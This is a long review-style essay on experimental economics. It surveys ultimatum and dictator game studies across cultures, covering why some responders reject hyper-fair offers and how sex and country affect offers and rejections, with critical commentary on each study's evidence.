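*The Ultimatum Game in Southwestern Tanzania* (Brian Paciotti and Craig Hadley, 2003) compared the Pimbwe and the Sukuma, who live side by side. The Sukuma have *sungusungu*, a grassroots justice organisation that settles disputes and punishes offenders across many villages, while Pimbwe institutions are more local. Sukuma proposers offered considerably more, and the shared environment can't explain the gap. The result fits the idea that people who rely on institutions connecting them to distant villagers learn to treat such people generously. But the comparison can't show that institutions are the cause, because the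 Sukuma also keep cattle and differ from the Pimbwe in other customs.

The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo live even closer together, in one village, yet their average offers were 18 points apart. The Au and Gnau of New Guinea speak different languages, but their villages are only 1.5 kilometres apart, and Henrich and colleagues report no significant difference between their offers. With 30 pairs in one village and 25 in the other, the experiment could have been too small to detect a gap of 5 to 10 points. In Mongolia, Francisco Gil-White found both similarities and differences between Torguud and Kazakh herders in the same region, and suggested that ecological pressures had influenced local norms.

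These comparisons show that people living in the same surroundings can still make different offers, but not that offers always differ between ethnic groups.

Land reform in Zimbabwe allows the opposite comparison, between people of the same culture who live under different conditions. In the 1980s, the government resettled Shona families in new villages, where they had fewer relatives among their neighbours than people in traditional villages did. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* is a reanalysis of ultimatum games with 234 people from both kinds of village. The model assumes that players lose utility when the division is unfair, and that they sometimes make mistakes, but seldom ones that greatly reduce their utility. The estimated weight on fairness was higher in the resettled villages.

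Both groups were Shona, so a norm common to all Shona can't explain the difference. People who had to build a community with strangers may have developed stronger norms for dealing with them. Or the families who moved may already have been different from those who stayed, which the games can't rule out because they took place only after resettlement.

### Is it the same game everywhere?

The argument so far depends on the ultimatum game measuring the same thing in every village. The philosopher Francesco Guala compared the game to a portable thermometer that researchers can use to measure how sensitive people are to social norms. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues that the comparison fails because the same script may mean different things to people in different places.

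Her main example is the Machiguenga. They told Henrich in interviews after the game that it was fun. Responders who got low offers thought they'd had the bad luck to draw the weaker role, not that the proposer had cheated them. If the game measured sensitivity to norms, the Machiguenga's low offers and ready acceptance would mean they are less sensitive to norms than students in Los Angeles. Jiménez-Buedo finds that absurd. It makes more sense to say that the Machiguenga followed other norms, or even that they played a different game under the same rules.

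This is a good argument against reading an average offer of 26% as roughly half as much fairness as an average of 48%, but it doesn't count against cultural explanations, because the habit of seeing a low offer as bad luck may itself be cultural. Jiménez-Buedo also goes somewhat too far when she says that the numbers have only local significance. Average offers seem to rise with market integration across continents, even if the relationship is loose, and that would be surprising if she were right.

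Players sometimes interpret a game by connecting it with something they already do. A public goods game, for example, reminded the Orma of a village collection, and richer men gave more in that game. If the fieldworkers had run only that game, they might have concluded that wealth makes Orma men generous in general.

The presence of an experimenter also affects giving, especially in dictator games. Jiménez-Buedo describes experiments in which dictators gave less when they could hide their choice, and in which many took money from the other person when the rules allowed it. Haley and Fessler found that people gave more when a picture of eyes was nearby. Some dictators may therefore be giving what they think the researcher expects. In a village, how much people care about the researcher's opinion could depend on whether he or she is a stranger or has lived there for years. Gurven (2004), in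 *Economic Games Among the Amazonian Tsimane*, doubts that the Tsimane, who have little history of anonymous dealings, treat the game as anonymous and one-shot.

Small changes in wording can also affect results. When Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara added a moral instruction, the average minimum acceptable offer rose by about 8 points in the impunity game but hardly changed in the ultimatum game. That increase is larger than many gaps between societies, so a translator who chose a word with moral overtones could create a false cultural difference in one game but not in another.

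Differences in method could plausibly explain small gaps in results, particularly when separate teams worked in different places. They are a poor explanation for the gap between the Achuar and the Quichua, who played under the same researcher in the same village, or for the variation among the Pahari Korwa.

### Priming people with cultural values

Another approach is priming, which means giving people a task that brings certain values to mind and then seeing whether their behaviour changes. Jiao and Zhao (2023) tried this in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* with 240 students at a university in Guangzhou, China.

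Students in the collectivist group read a story and circled words such as "we" and "ours", then imagined that someone's team had reached a tennis final. Students in the individualist group circled "I" and "my" and imagined a player competing alone. A third group read unrelated texts. Everyone then made ten ultimatum offers, with stakes of 100 to 1,000 tokens, and responded to ten offers from others in the same group. They got no feedback between rounds. They then made ten dictator decisions. The computer picked a few rounds at random for payment, at 40 tokens to the yuan.

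| | Collectivist priming | Individualist priming | No priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ultimatum offer | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Share of all ultimatum offers accepted | 78.8% | 72.9% | 77.9% |
| Mean dictator offer | 16.5% | 14.7% | 16.6% |

Priming did not significantly change ultimatum offers. But the acceptance rate was about 6 percentage points higher after collectivist priming than after individualist priming, and this difference remained when Jiao and Zhao controlled for the size of the offer. The difference in dictator offers was small and only marginally significant.

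Jiao and Zhao suggest that proposers primed with collectivist values wanted to give more, but that some other effect cancelled this out. The experiment doesn't test that idea, and it's simpler to conclude that priming didn't affect offers. For responders, they suggest that collectivist values make people care more about the two players' combined earnings or about avoiding offence, either of which would make rejecting an offer less attractive.

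The collectivist group behaved almost exactly like the group with no priming, so any effect came from the individualist task. Jiao and Zhao argue that Chinese students already hold collectivist values, which a reminder can't strengthen much. But the difference between individualist priming and no priming is fragile, because it is significant only at the 10% level in the regression that allows for similarities within groups of players.

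Their claim that collectivist priming makes people more tolerant of very low offers is weaker still. They estimated a very large effect on offers of 20% or less when they compared only the two primed groups, but when they analysed all three groups together, the estimated gap between those two groups was about a sixteenth as large and well within the margin of error.

Unlike comparisons between countries, the priming experiment assigns students to tasks at random, so their backgrounds can't explain an average difference between the groups. But it tests only whether a few minutes of thinking about "I" or "we" alters a decision soon afterwards. It can't show how growing up in a collectivist society affects decisions, or that the same values explain why countries differ. Comparisons between countries give little evidence for that explanation. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant link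 between national individualism scores and either offers or rejections, and their Asian samples, if anything, rejected more often than American ones.

Jiao and Zhao also cite a study by Zhu, Gigerenzer and Huangfu, which found that Chinese citizens offered more in both the ultimatum and dictator games the longer they had lived under the planned economy. Decades under an economic system should shape people more than a word exercise does. But age could also explain the result, because people who spent more years under the planned economy are older, and older people made somewhat higher ultimatum offers across the second field project.

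### When children begin to differ

If offers reflect local norms that people learn, young children should behave more alike across societies than older children do, and children in each society should move towards what the adults around them consider right as they grow up.

House and colleagues tested this in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2020) with a dictator-style sharing game in eight societies. Adults' choices matched what other members of their society judged to be correct, which is separate evidence about norms that offers and rejections alone can't provide. Children in all eight societies became more responsive to new norms in a similar way as they grew up. Differences between societies in how much children shared emerged over the same years, in middle childhood.

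In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) went beyond sharing to study fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 from the urban United States, Canada, Peru, rural Uganda and the Shuar of Ecuador. They also asked 163 other children and 86 adults from the same communities what people ought to do. Behaviour and norms varied substantially between the societies, and children's behaviour and judgements tended to converge on those of their own community in middle childhood.

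Some children tried to get as much as they could for themselves, some generally cooperated, and others cooperated depending on what their partner did. The share of children using each strategy changed with age and differed between societies. A child who becomes more generous in one task may therefore be changing how they deal with other people more broadly.

Both studies support the view that children learn local norms. A purely innate sense of fairness would not lead children towards different standards in different places. Individual adjustment to local conditions is harder to rule out, because children in one community grow up with the same food supply and neighbours. But individual adjustment gives no particular reason to expect behaviour to match what people say is right, and House and colleagues found that match among adults.

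The evidence from children doesn't establish how widely people share a norm. A Shuar child who learns the standard of one village may be learning something that all Shuar believe or something peculiar to that village, and researchers would need samples from many villages to know which. The children in the sharing game also had no offers to reject, so their choices can't show when a child learns that a low offer deserves rejection.

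## Why do some responders reject more than half of the money?

Some responders refuse hyper-fair offers, which are offers of more than half the stake. A responder who refuses 80% gives up four times as much as the proposer loses, whereas one who refuses 20% gives up a small sum to deprive a stingy proposer of a much larger one. Spite, retaliation and dislike of being behind can't explain why someone would give up the larger share when the proposer was generous.

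### What a refusal would require

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a responder who accepts an offer x above one half ends up ahead, so only the weight b on being ahead matters. The responder gets x, the proposer gets 1 − x, and the gap is 2x − 1. Accepting gives utility x − b(2x − 1), and refusing gives zero. The responder therefore refuses when

b > x/(2x − 1).

The right-hand side is 3 for an offer of 60%, about 1.33 for 80% and 1 for the whole stake. It never falls below 1, so a responder rejects a hyper-fair offer only if b is above 1.

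Fehr and Schmidt rule this out by assuming that b is below 1. Someone who is ahead and burns a dollar shortens the lead by a dollar, so a person with b above 1 would burn money just to be less far ahead. That seems implausible, and the average estimate of b in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is only about a third.

Other well-known theories don't allow for these refusals either. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang, 2004) points out that in Bolton and Ockenfels's model, where people care about how close their share is to an equal one, nobody demands more than half or rejects an offer of more than half. In Falk and Fischbacher's model of reciprocity, responders also accept everything above half.

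The model that Barr and colleagues applied to the second field project is an exception. It squares the gap between the players, and it predicts that a responder will refuse an offer of the whole stake if α, the dislike of inequality, is above 4.

### Where people refuse hyper-fair offers

The behaviour first attracted wide attention in studies of the Au and Gnau of New Guinea. Henrich and colleagues couldn't estimate an income-maximising offer there, because raising an offer didn't make responders more likely to accept it. In the second project, each responder answered every possible offer, and the Au looked less erratic. They all accepted exactly half, and rejections became more common as offers moved towards either extreme.

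*Confusion or fairness in the field?* (Bahry and Wilson, 2006) later reported the same pattern in a very different setting, the multi-ethnic Russian republics of Tatarstan and Sakha. According to Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 56% of responders there had non-monotone strategies, meaning that they accepted some offer but refused a higher one. Bahry and Wilson write that almost as many responders refused both very low and very high offers as followed the usual pattern, so the 56% may include some irregular answers. Proposers made unusually many equal offers, which are the safest choice when responders may refuse offers on either side of half.

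Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues also collected results from richer countries. In a Dutch household panel, 41% of 355 responders had non-monotone strategies. When a German newspaper invited its readers to play, 97 of the 1,035 who took part (9%) refused both low and hyper-fair offers. These percentages may not reflect national traits, because the experiments differed in procedure and in who took part.

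In the second field project, the highest offer responders would accept was lower, on average, in Accra, a large city, and in the Colombian fishing communities of Sanquianga than among the Au. A custom of competitive gift-giving therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may still matter in New Guinea.

The same data give some support to the idea that people dislike being far ahead. In five populations (the Hadza, the Tsimane, the Gusii, the Maragoli and students at Emory University), all 133 responders would accept the whole stake. Of the 14 populations where researchers asked about high offers, these five had the lowest average dictator gifts. If refusals had nothing to do with generosity, that match would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times. This calculation treats the populations as independent, although the Gusii and Maragoli are neighbours.

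### Gifts that create obligations

Henrich and colleagues suggest that the Au and Gnau treated high offers like large gifts. In their villages, and across much of Melanesia, people gain status by giving. Anyone who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, is strongly obliged to repay it. Unpaid debts accumulate and put the receiver in a subordinate position. The giver may also demand repayment at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support. People therefore often refuse very large gifts.

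Nobody could collect such a debt in an anonymous, one-shot game. The explanation therefore works only if people who grow up with these customs acquire values or expectations that they carry into the experiment. It would then explain why proposers offer more than half and why responders refuse those offers. Henrich and colleagues add that the offers may be the more unusual part, since many societies disapprove of excessive generosity.

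The account fits what anthropologists know about the region, but it doesn't come from the players, because the researchers didn't interview them after the games in either village. Tracer, who ran the games, gives a more cautious explanation in *Market integration, reciprocity and fairness in rural Papua New Guinea* (2004). He attributes the results partly to beliefs about generosity and debt, but also to people's unfamiliarity with impersonal transactions and possibly to differences in market integration between the two villages.

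Better evidence comes from the Sursurunga, who live on the island of New Ireland. In *Economic Experimental Game Results from the Sursurunga of New Ireland*, Bolyanatz describes a society in which people take great care to repay exactly what they owe. Someone who receives pork at a feast may later return a piece of the same size, cut to match a palm-frond rib used to measure the original gift. People say returning less looks mean, while returning more makes the other person uncomfortable.

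Giving too much can even be hostile. In 1998, a woman flew into a rage at her husband for borrowing her sandals, abused his mother and brother when they tried to calm her, and took a half-hearted swing at her mother-in-law with a bush knife. After weeks of cold silence, the mother-in-law held a *gomgom*, a feast for the entire village. This left the younger woman no good choice, because custom required her to end the feud if she came and ate, and everyone would see her rejecting peace if she stayed away.

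Bolyanatz thinks such experiences help explain why some Sursurunga responders refused high offers, but the responders' own answers suggest a simpler reason. When he asked how they would have felt about an offer of all ten coins, they mostly spoke of shame, or of pity for a proposer left with nothing. One said, "It doesn't feel right that I should get it all." None of the ten answers he quotes mentions a debt or a proposer trying to gain power over the responder.

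Pity for the proposer alone can't explain why someone would refuse the whole stake, because the proposer gets nothing either way. Refusing does spare the responder the embarrassment of having everything. These answers therefore fit a dislike of being far ahead better than a wish to help the proposer. However, people gave them after the game, and most were talking about an offer they had never received.

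The idea of hostile giving fits Sursurunga proposers less well. A third of them offered more than half in the ultimatum game, and it seems unlikely that so many were being aggressive towards an anonymous neighbour. Of the five dictators who gave more than half, two said they wanted to help or be generous, though another said that you have to give more than others do, which sounds more like competition for status.

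### What groups in Chengdu said on video

Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues wanted to hear people's reasons while they were deciding. In 2001 and 2002, they recruited 208 students at Sichuan University in Chengdu, China, and divided them into 36 proposer groups and 36 responder groups. Each group had three members, except for eight groups that had two because someone didn't turn up.

The stake was 20 tokens. For every token a group earned, each member received 2 yuan, so accepting 19 tokens would have paid each person 38 yuan, about an hour's wage in a student job. Proposer and responder groups sat in separate rooms and never met. Each responder group had 15 minutes to decide whether to accept or refuse each possible offer from 0 to 20, and all members had to sign the answer sheet. Cameras recorded the discussions.

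Twelve pairs of groups played the standard game, and another 12 pairs played each of two variants. In both variants, the proposers received 8 tokens after a refusal. The responders received nothing after a refusal in one variant and 2 tokens in the other.

| Version | Mean offer | Average lowest offer accepted | Groups refusing some hyper-fair offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 41% | 20% | 7 of 12 |
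| After a refusal: proposers 8, responders 0 | 34% | 12.5% | 7 of 12 |
| After a refusal: proposers 8, responders 2 | 32% | 22% | 5 of 12 |

In the standard game, the offers and how responders treated low ones were typical of students elsewhere. But in total, 19 of the 36 responder groups rejected at least one offer of more than half the money.

Two trained coders independently sorted the reasons these 19 groups gave. They counted a group under a motive if any member mentioned it, and most groups mentioned several.

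| Motive | Share of the 19 groups |
|---|---|
| Social concern | 58% |
| The group's own rules for deciding | 53% |
| Such an offer is unlikely | 42% |
| Emotional, ethical or moral reasons | 16% |
| Unpleasant numbers | 11% |
| Mistake on the answer sheet | 5% |
| Avoiding an obligation to repay | 0% |

Some of the social concern matched the predictions of inequality aversion theory. One group rejected 19 tokens because the split left "such a small amount for them and so much for us". In another group, a member called a 14 to 6 split unacceptable on grounds of fairness, whichever side got more.

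However, the category is broader than its name suggests, because it includes groups that refused everything outside a middle range and groups that thought extreme splits unlikely. In one discussion, a student said the proposers wouldn't choose either extreme, another agreed, and the first then suggested rejecting both. These students were predicting what the proposers would do rather than showing concern for them. The 58% is therefore probably too high as a measure of how many groups cared about the other side's share.

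The two variants also test whether responders refused in order to help proposers. When proposers receive 8 tokens after a refusal, they are better off if an offer of 13 or more is rejected. If responders had mainly wanted to help, they should have refused hyper-fair offers more often in these variants and talked more about the proposers' interests, but they did neither. Six of the seven refusing groups in the standard game voiced social concern, compared with five of the 12 in the variants. The numbers are too small to establish a difference, but the counts don't suggest that responders were giving up money to benefit proposers.

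The groups had different rules of their own. One group settled its answers with rock, paper, scissors, and another rejected 11 tokens as a deliberate gamble. A third mistakenly thought it would earn money only if its answer somehow matched the proposers' choice. The unpleasant numbers included 4 and 14, which students considered unlucky because they sound like the word for death.

Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues had expected to hear the gift account, because large gifts create strong obligations in China too. But no group explicitly said that it rejected an offer to avoid having to repay it. Some suspected a trick, and one student compared a very high offer to cake falling from heaven. Suspicion of generous strangers is partly similar to the gift account, but it can arise without a custom of repayment.

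People on camera might refuse high offers to avoid looking greedy in front of their group. To test this, the researchers repeated the game with individuals who played unobserved. They report that 47% of these responders refused at least one hyper-fair offer, but their count, 38 of 89, is 43%. Either figure is close enough to the groups' 53% that neither the cameras nor the other group members can be the main cause of the refusals.

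### Were the responders confused?

Some of these rejections were certainly mistakes. One Chengdu group meant to refuse an offer of nothing and marked the offer of everything instead. Seven of the 19 groups accepted and refused offers in no clear order, and groups with their own rules were especially likely to do so. But the other 12, a third of all the responder groups, had clear cutoffs. They usually accepted a middle range and refused the offers on either side, a pattern that misunderstanding doesn't naturally produce.

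The Sursurunga results are similarly mixed. Eight of the 29 responders refused exactly half, and one of them realised almost at once that he had misunderstood. Four others, who were close relatives, refused everything except the whole stake and said they wanted all or nothing. They refused offers of 60 to 90% because they wanted more, not because they were embarrassed by being offered too much. Two of them apparently believed refusing these offers would maximise their income.

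But Bolyanatz found that people who refused an offer of half needed no more practice examples than those who accepted, and if anything they tended to be better educated. So confusion explains some of the strangest answers, but probably not the general tendency to refuse very high offers.

### Do these refusals cost anything?

Under the strategy method, refusing an offer costs money only if the proposer makes it. In the second field project, only 7% of ultimatum offers were above half. If a Chengdu student thought there was a 1% chance of receiving 16 tokens, refusing them would cost an expected 0.32 yuan. People can therefore reject such offers to look fair or follow a superstition at little expected cost.

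This is a serious objection to using the percentages to predict what people would do with real money in front of them. But the low cost of refusing doesn't by itself explain why anyone refuses. Accepting an offer that will never come costs nothing either, so people who refuse must have some other reason, even a weak one. The second field project used the same procedure everywhere, yet in five populations nobody refused an offer of the whole stake. The low cost of refusing may let people express a dislike of being far ahead, but it doesn't seem to create that dislike.

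People also refuse real hyper-fair offers. The Au and Gnau did so in the first field project, as did a small share of the American and Japanese students in Roth and colleagues' experiment. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues mention a classroom game in which proposers could choose only between two hyper-fair offers, played with researchers at a university in eastern China. Responders knew they would be offered one of the two, and some still refused, though the paper gives no numbers.

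An experiment by Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie suggests that some responders accept offers they mildly object to when their only alternative is to reject them. The researchers let some responders shrink the total stake by any amount while the proposed percentage split stayed the same. About 25% of these responders shrank the stake both for low offers and for offers of more than half. Among responders who could only accept or reject, about 5% rejected both kinds of offer.

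The squared model can account for this difference. Suppose a responder can keep a fraction s of an offer of the whole stake, so that the proposer gets nothing whatever s is. The responder's utility is

s − (α/4)s².

People with an α above 2 gain utility by shrinking the stake slightly from s = 1, but only those with an α above 4 would rather destroy it completely than accept it. People with an α between 2 and 4 would therefore shrink the stake if they could, but accept it at full size if the only alternative were nothing. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, by contrast, nobody with b below 1 would shrink a hyper-fair offer.

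### Experiments that cannot detect it

Many researchers ask only for a minimum acceptable offer, so they don't record these refusals. The second field project has no data on them for rural Missouri, because the researchers tested an early version of the procedure there and didn't ask about maximum acceptable offers.

Experiments with direct response have a different limitation, because they produce few hyper-fair offers. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues describe one such collection of games, in which Falk and colleagues let proposers choose between one low and one high offer. About 13 proposers chose the high offer and one responder rejected it, a rejection rate of 8%. With so few offers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about a third.

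## Do men and women offer and reject differently, and does it depend on the country?

Men and women might differ in how much they offer and in how likely they are to reject a given offer. Players of either sex might also treat male and female partners differently. Experiments often don't separate these possibilities. As with countries, a higher rejection rate may only mean that the offers were lower, so researchers have to compare responses to offers of the same size. To test whether the partner's sex matters, they also have to reveal it, which the usual anonymous game doesn't do.

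### Two experiments from 2001

Eckel and Grossman's *Chivalry and Solidarity in Ultimatum Games* and Solnick's *Gender Differences in the Ultimatum Game*, two of the most cited studies, reached partly opposite conclusions in the same 2001 issue of *Economic Inquiry*.

| | Eckel and Grossman | Solnick |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Eight | One |
| What players knew | They saw the group of four opposite, but not which of the four was their partner | In one treatment nothing, in the other the partner's first name |
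| How responders decided | They answered an actual offer | They stated a minimum acceptable offer |
| Women's offers compared with men's | Somewhat higher | No different |
| Offers to women compared with offers to men | Lower | Lower, particularly when a woman made the offer |
| Treatment of women's offers | Responders accepted them more readily | Responders demanded more |
| Women paired with women | Almost always agreed | Failed to agree most often |

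Eckel and Grossman found that responders accepted women's offers more readily, which they called chivalry, and that women paired with women almost always reached agreement, which they called solidarity. Solnick found neither pattern. In her experiment, responders of both sexes set a higher minimum acceptable offer when the proposer was a woman, and proposers offered women less, so women earned less in both roles.

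García-Gallego, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and Georgantzís (2020) compare the two studies in *Country Differences in Ultimatum Wage Bargaining with a Real Task* and conclude that men's and women's offers differed little in both. The studies' results differ mainly in how often women rejected offers from other women.

Any of the differences in design could be responsible. Over eight rounds, players can learn which offers succeed. People who can see the other side may want to seem decent, and they may respond to appearance as well as sex. In an earlier experiment by Solnick and Schweitzer, proposers offered more to attractive people, although attractive people didn't demand more. Stating a minimum in advance also puts some distance between the responder and the proposer. Flinkenflogel, Novin and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Moderates the Influence of Self-Construal Priming on Fairness Considerations*,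 suggest that this distance made the women in Solnick's experiment more willing to refuse, and that sitting opposite a group had the opposite effect. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### The same game, tried again

Solnick's results have not replicated well, so there may be less to explain than the table suggests. Li, Qin and Houser (2025), in *Revisiting gender differences in ultimatum bargaining*, repeated her game at a large American university and a large Chinese one and found little evidence of sex differences. Her original result may have come from chance or from something particular to her participants.

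A German experiment supports the same conclusion. Leon-Mejia and Miller (2007), in *The Devil is in the Details*, had 160 students in Jena play a single ultimatum game in which responders accepted or refused each of nine possible offers. Most players read a short description that gave their partner's sex and whether the partner came from Jena. The description included the place of origin to disguise the study's purpose, which only about one player in seven guessed. A control group learned only the place of origin.

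| | Partner is a man | Partner is a woman | Partner's sex unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's mean offer | 41.9% | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Women's mean offer | 41.3% | 41.3% | 32.5% |
| Men's mean minimum acceptable offer | 23.8% | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| Women's mean minimum acceptable offer | 19.4% | 20.6% | 32.5% |

(The two minimums in the last column follow from the published averages.)

Overall, men and women didn't differ significantly in what they offered or demanded, and the partner's sex made no significant difference either. Both sexes demanded more from women, as in Solnick's experiment, but only by about one percentage point.

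Leon-Mejia and Miller emphasise the last column. Women who knew their partner's sex offered more and demanded less than women who didn't, while men's behaviour didn't change significantly. They conclude that women respond more to the social details of an experiment. But the control group had only eight women in each role, so two or three unusually tough bargainers could have produced averages like these. The men's minimums moved by 7 or 8 points in the opposite direction, which shows how much averages of eight people can shift.

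### Aversion to risk

Many researchers have suspected that women and men make different offers because women dislike risk more. Proposers who dislike risk should offer more to avoid rejection, but a responder deciding on an actual offer takes no risk. If dislike of risk were the whole explanation, women would offer more than men but reject offers just as often.

García-Gallego, Georgantzís and Jaramillo-Gutiérrez (2012) tested this in *Gender differences in ultimatum games* by framing the game as a salary negotiation between an employer and an employee and measuring each player's attitude to risk separately. An earlier version, *Cultural and Risk-Related Determinants of Gender Differences in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Jaramillo Gutiérrez, Georgantzís and colleagues, 2007), reports that women were more risk-averse than men, as expected. Yet Spanish women offered lower wages than Spanish men did.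 Risk aversion should have raised the women's offers, so the gap would presumably have been wider if both sexes had felt the same about risk. Risk aversion also can't explain why Spanish women refused offers more often.

In the three-country study of 2020, the same researchers asked whether the pattern depends on where people live. They recruited 20 students in each of Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom. An employer offered an employee a share of 10 units of money for putting 20 numbered letters into the matching envelopes. Employees who accepted had to do the work in the rounds the computer later picked for payment. Players kept their roles for at least 30 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round.

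| | Men's mean offer | Women's mean offer | Men's chance of refusing a given offer, compared with women's | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 41.1% | 39.8% | 25 points lower | 3 men, 7 women |
| Spain | 45.3% | 38.0% | 35 points lower | 2 men, 8 women |
| United Kingdom | 49.1% | 50.6% | 30 points higher | 6 men, 4 women |

British men rejected more offers than British women, which appears to reverse the pattern in southern Europe. García-Gallego and colleagues suggest that Britain's higher living standards and history of trade unions may have raised wage expectations, but this wouldn't explain the difference between British men and women.

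The last column shows how weak the evidence is. The paper doesn't list the employees by sex, but its averages imply these numbers. The Spanish result compares eight women with two men, who accepted everything above 32%. The researchers argue that repetition makes up for the small number of pairs, but 33 decisions by one man are mostly evidence about that man. The standard deviation of offers among the six Spanish women who made them was over four times that among the four men, so one woman who offered almost nothing could account for most of the gap in offers.

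### Two opposite results from Pakistan

Two experiments in Pakistan reached different conclusions about which sex is more generous. Because both took place in the same country, they help check cultural explanations. Hasan and Ejaz (2013), in *Testing for Differences across Genders*, had 146 students at the International Islamic University in Islamabad divide 50 rupees in same-sex pairs. Razzaque (2009), in *The Ultimatum Game and Gender Effect*, had 260 students at five institutions divide 100 rupees in each of four rounds.

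| | Men's mean offer | Women's mean offer | Men's offers refused | Women's offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamabad: same-sex pairs | 43% | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| Razzaque, round 1: partner's sex unknown | 40.5% | 37.5% | 9% | 34% |
| Razzaque, round 2: same-sex pairs, partner's sex unknown | 41.3% | 38.7% | 22% | 31% |
| Razzaque, rounds 3 and 4: mixed pairs, face to face | 49.5% | 42.7% | 7% | 26% |

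In Razzaque's study in Pakistan, men offered more than women in every round, though the difference in round 2 is not significant at the 5% level. The gap was widest when men and women sat facing each other. About 29% of the men's offers to women were then above half, compared with 3% of the women's offers to men. But in the United States and Russia, Botelho and colleagues found that women offered about 45% and men about a third. Razzaque attributes such contrasts to Pakistani culture.

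The face-to-face rounds can't support that conclusion. Men made all the offers in round 3, and the same pairs swapped roles for round 4, so each woman had already seen the man's offer when she made hers. Every face-to-face pair was also a man and a woman, so men may have offered more because their partner was a woman or because someone was looking at them. The pattern isn't unique to Pakistan either, since Saad and Gill had already found that men elsewhere offered more to women than to men.

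Men refused more than women in round 4 because they received far more offers of 31 to 40%, not because they were stricter. Women refused six of 13 such offers, and men refused about half of 41. Razzaque also found no significant sex difference in rejections after controlling for the offer.

In Islamabad, all the women played on one day and the men on two others. All the women were graduate students, while about a third of the men were undergraduates. Any effect of the day or level of study would therefore look like a difference between the sexes. The median offer was the same for men and women, but the men's offers varied much more, so a minority of men with very low offers lowered the men's average.

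Those low offers also explain much of the gap between men's refusal rate (40%) and women's (8%). Hasan and Ejaz tried to control for offer size and estimated that a woman was nine times as likely as a man to accept an offer of 10%. But women received very few low offers and refused only three, so this estimate is mostly extrapolation.

### Egypt and Germany

*Sharing norms and negotiations across cultures* (Lange, Miniesy and colleagues, 2023) provides the most informative comparison because it varies sex and country together. In December 2019, the researchers recruited 592 students at the University of Hamburg and the British University in Egypt, with 148 men and 148 women in each country. Each student learned their partner's sex and country, for example that the partner was a German woman. This produced 16 combinations of participant and partner by sex and country, with 37 people making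 decisions in each.

Everyone first played three dictator games with 100 tokens. The partner received exactly what the dictator gave up in one game, twice as much in another, and half as much in the third. Players then made an ultimatum offer and stated which offers they would accept. They could also earn extra tokens by correctly guessing what their partner would do. The table shows the average number of tokens given up across the three dictator games.

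| | To a German man | To a German woman | To an Egyptian man | To an Egyptian woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German men | 27 | 27 | 26 | 33 |
| German women | 38 | 30 | 27 | 38 |
| Egyptian men | 42 | 43 | 44 | 43 |
| Egyptian women | 40 | 46 | 39 | 39 |

Giving differed more by country than by sex. Egyptians gave more than Germans, and Egyptian men and women gave similar amounts. In the ordinary dictator game, 64% of German men gave anything, compared with over 90% of Egyptians of either sex.

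Varying how much the partner receives for each token given up helps to show what dictators were aiming for. If the partner receives α tokens per token, a dictator with 100 tokens who wants equal earnings gives up 100/(1 + α). That is 33 tokens when the partner receives double, 50 in the ordinary game and 67 when the partner receives half. Someone who cares about equality should therefore give up more tokens when each one is worth less to the partner. Egyptians of both sexes and German women did so, while German men gave up fewer. But the Egyptians gave up only about 5 more tokens each time the amount received per token halved, compared with 17 for someone aiming only for equal earnings, so equality was at most one of their aims.

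The German pattern resembles earlier American results, in which men give more than women when giving costs little and women give more when it costs a lot. The Egyptian students showed no such sex difference. Lange and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Doñate-Buendía and colleagues, which finds that sex differences in dictator games depend on cultural context. *Gender differences in the dictator experiment*, by Gong, Yan and Yang, reports such a contrast between two neighbouring peoples in southwestern China. Men gave more than women among the matrilineal Mosuo, the reverse of the usual American result, and the sexes didn't differ among the patriarchal Yi.

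Only German women varied their gifts significantly with the partner's identity. They gave about 12 tokens less to Egyptian men than to German men, but they also gave about 8 tokens less to German women than to German men, so hostility to foreigners can't be the whole explanation. There are six comparisons between types of partner for each of the four groups of givers, or 24 in all, and about one would be significant by chance. Four were significant among German women in the ordinary dictator game, more than would usually occur by chance. But the smallest p-value was 0.009, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for 24 tests.

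Expectations were furthest from behaviour in pairings between Germans and Egyptian men. In the ordinary dictator game, German men expected 24 tokens from Egyptian men, who actually gave them 43. German women expected 23 and got 38. Egyptian men expected 41 from German men and 43 from German women but received 25 and 29. Lange and colleagues interpret the low German expectations as prejudice. A simpler explanation could account for much of the mismatch: players generally expected their partners to give about what they gave themselves. A German man who gives 25 tokens and expects the same from others will underestimate a generous Egyptian even if he isn't prejudiced. But this doesn't obviously explain why the strong mismatches across countries involved Egyptian men rather than Egyptian women, so prejudice may have contributed.

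In the ultimatum game, German men offered significantly more than they had given as dictators, whoever the partner was. German women raised their offers only to Egyptian men, the group to which they had given least. Egyptians mostly offered about what they had given as dictators. This fits the finding by Cochard and colleagues that the gap between ultimatum offers and dictator giving widens with a country's economic development.

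Surprisingly, Egyptian women offered Egyptian men less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Lange and colleagues suggest that the women may have expected proud men to refuse generous offers. But offers of exactly half were accepted most often, and the women gave these men only about 39 tokens on average in the dictator game, so most of them would have made rejection more likely by offering less. The result may well be due to chance, since the study compared 16 pairings and the p-value for this one was 0.028.

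The following acceptance rates come from the model that Lange and colleagues fitted to the responders' answers.

| Responders | Accept 20% | Accept 50% | Accept the whole stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men | 53% | 93% | 94% |
| German women | 46% | 92% | 87% |
| Egyptian men | 43% | 76% | 57% |
| Egyptian women | 52% | 79% | 64% |

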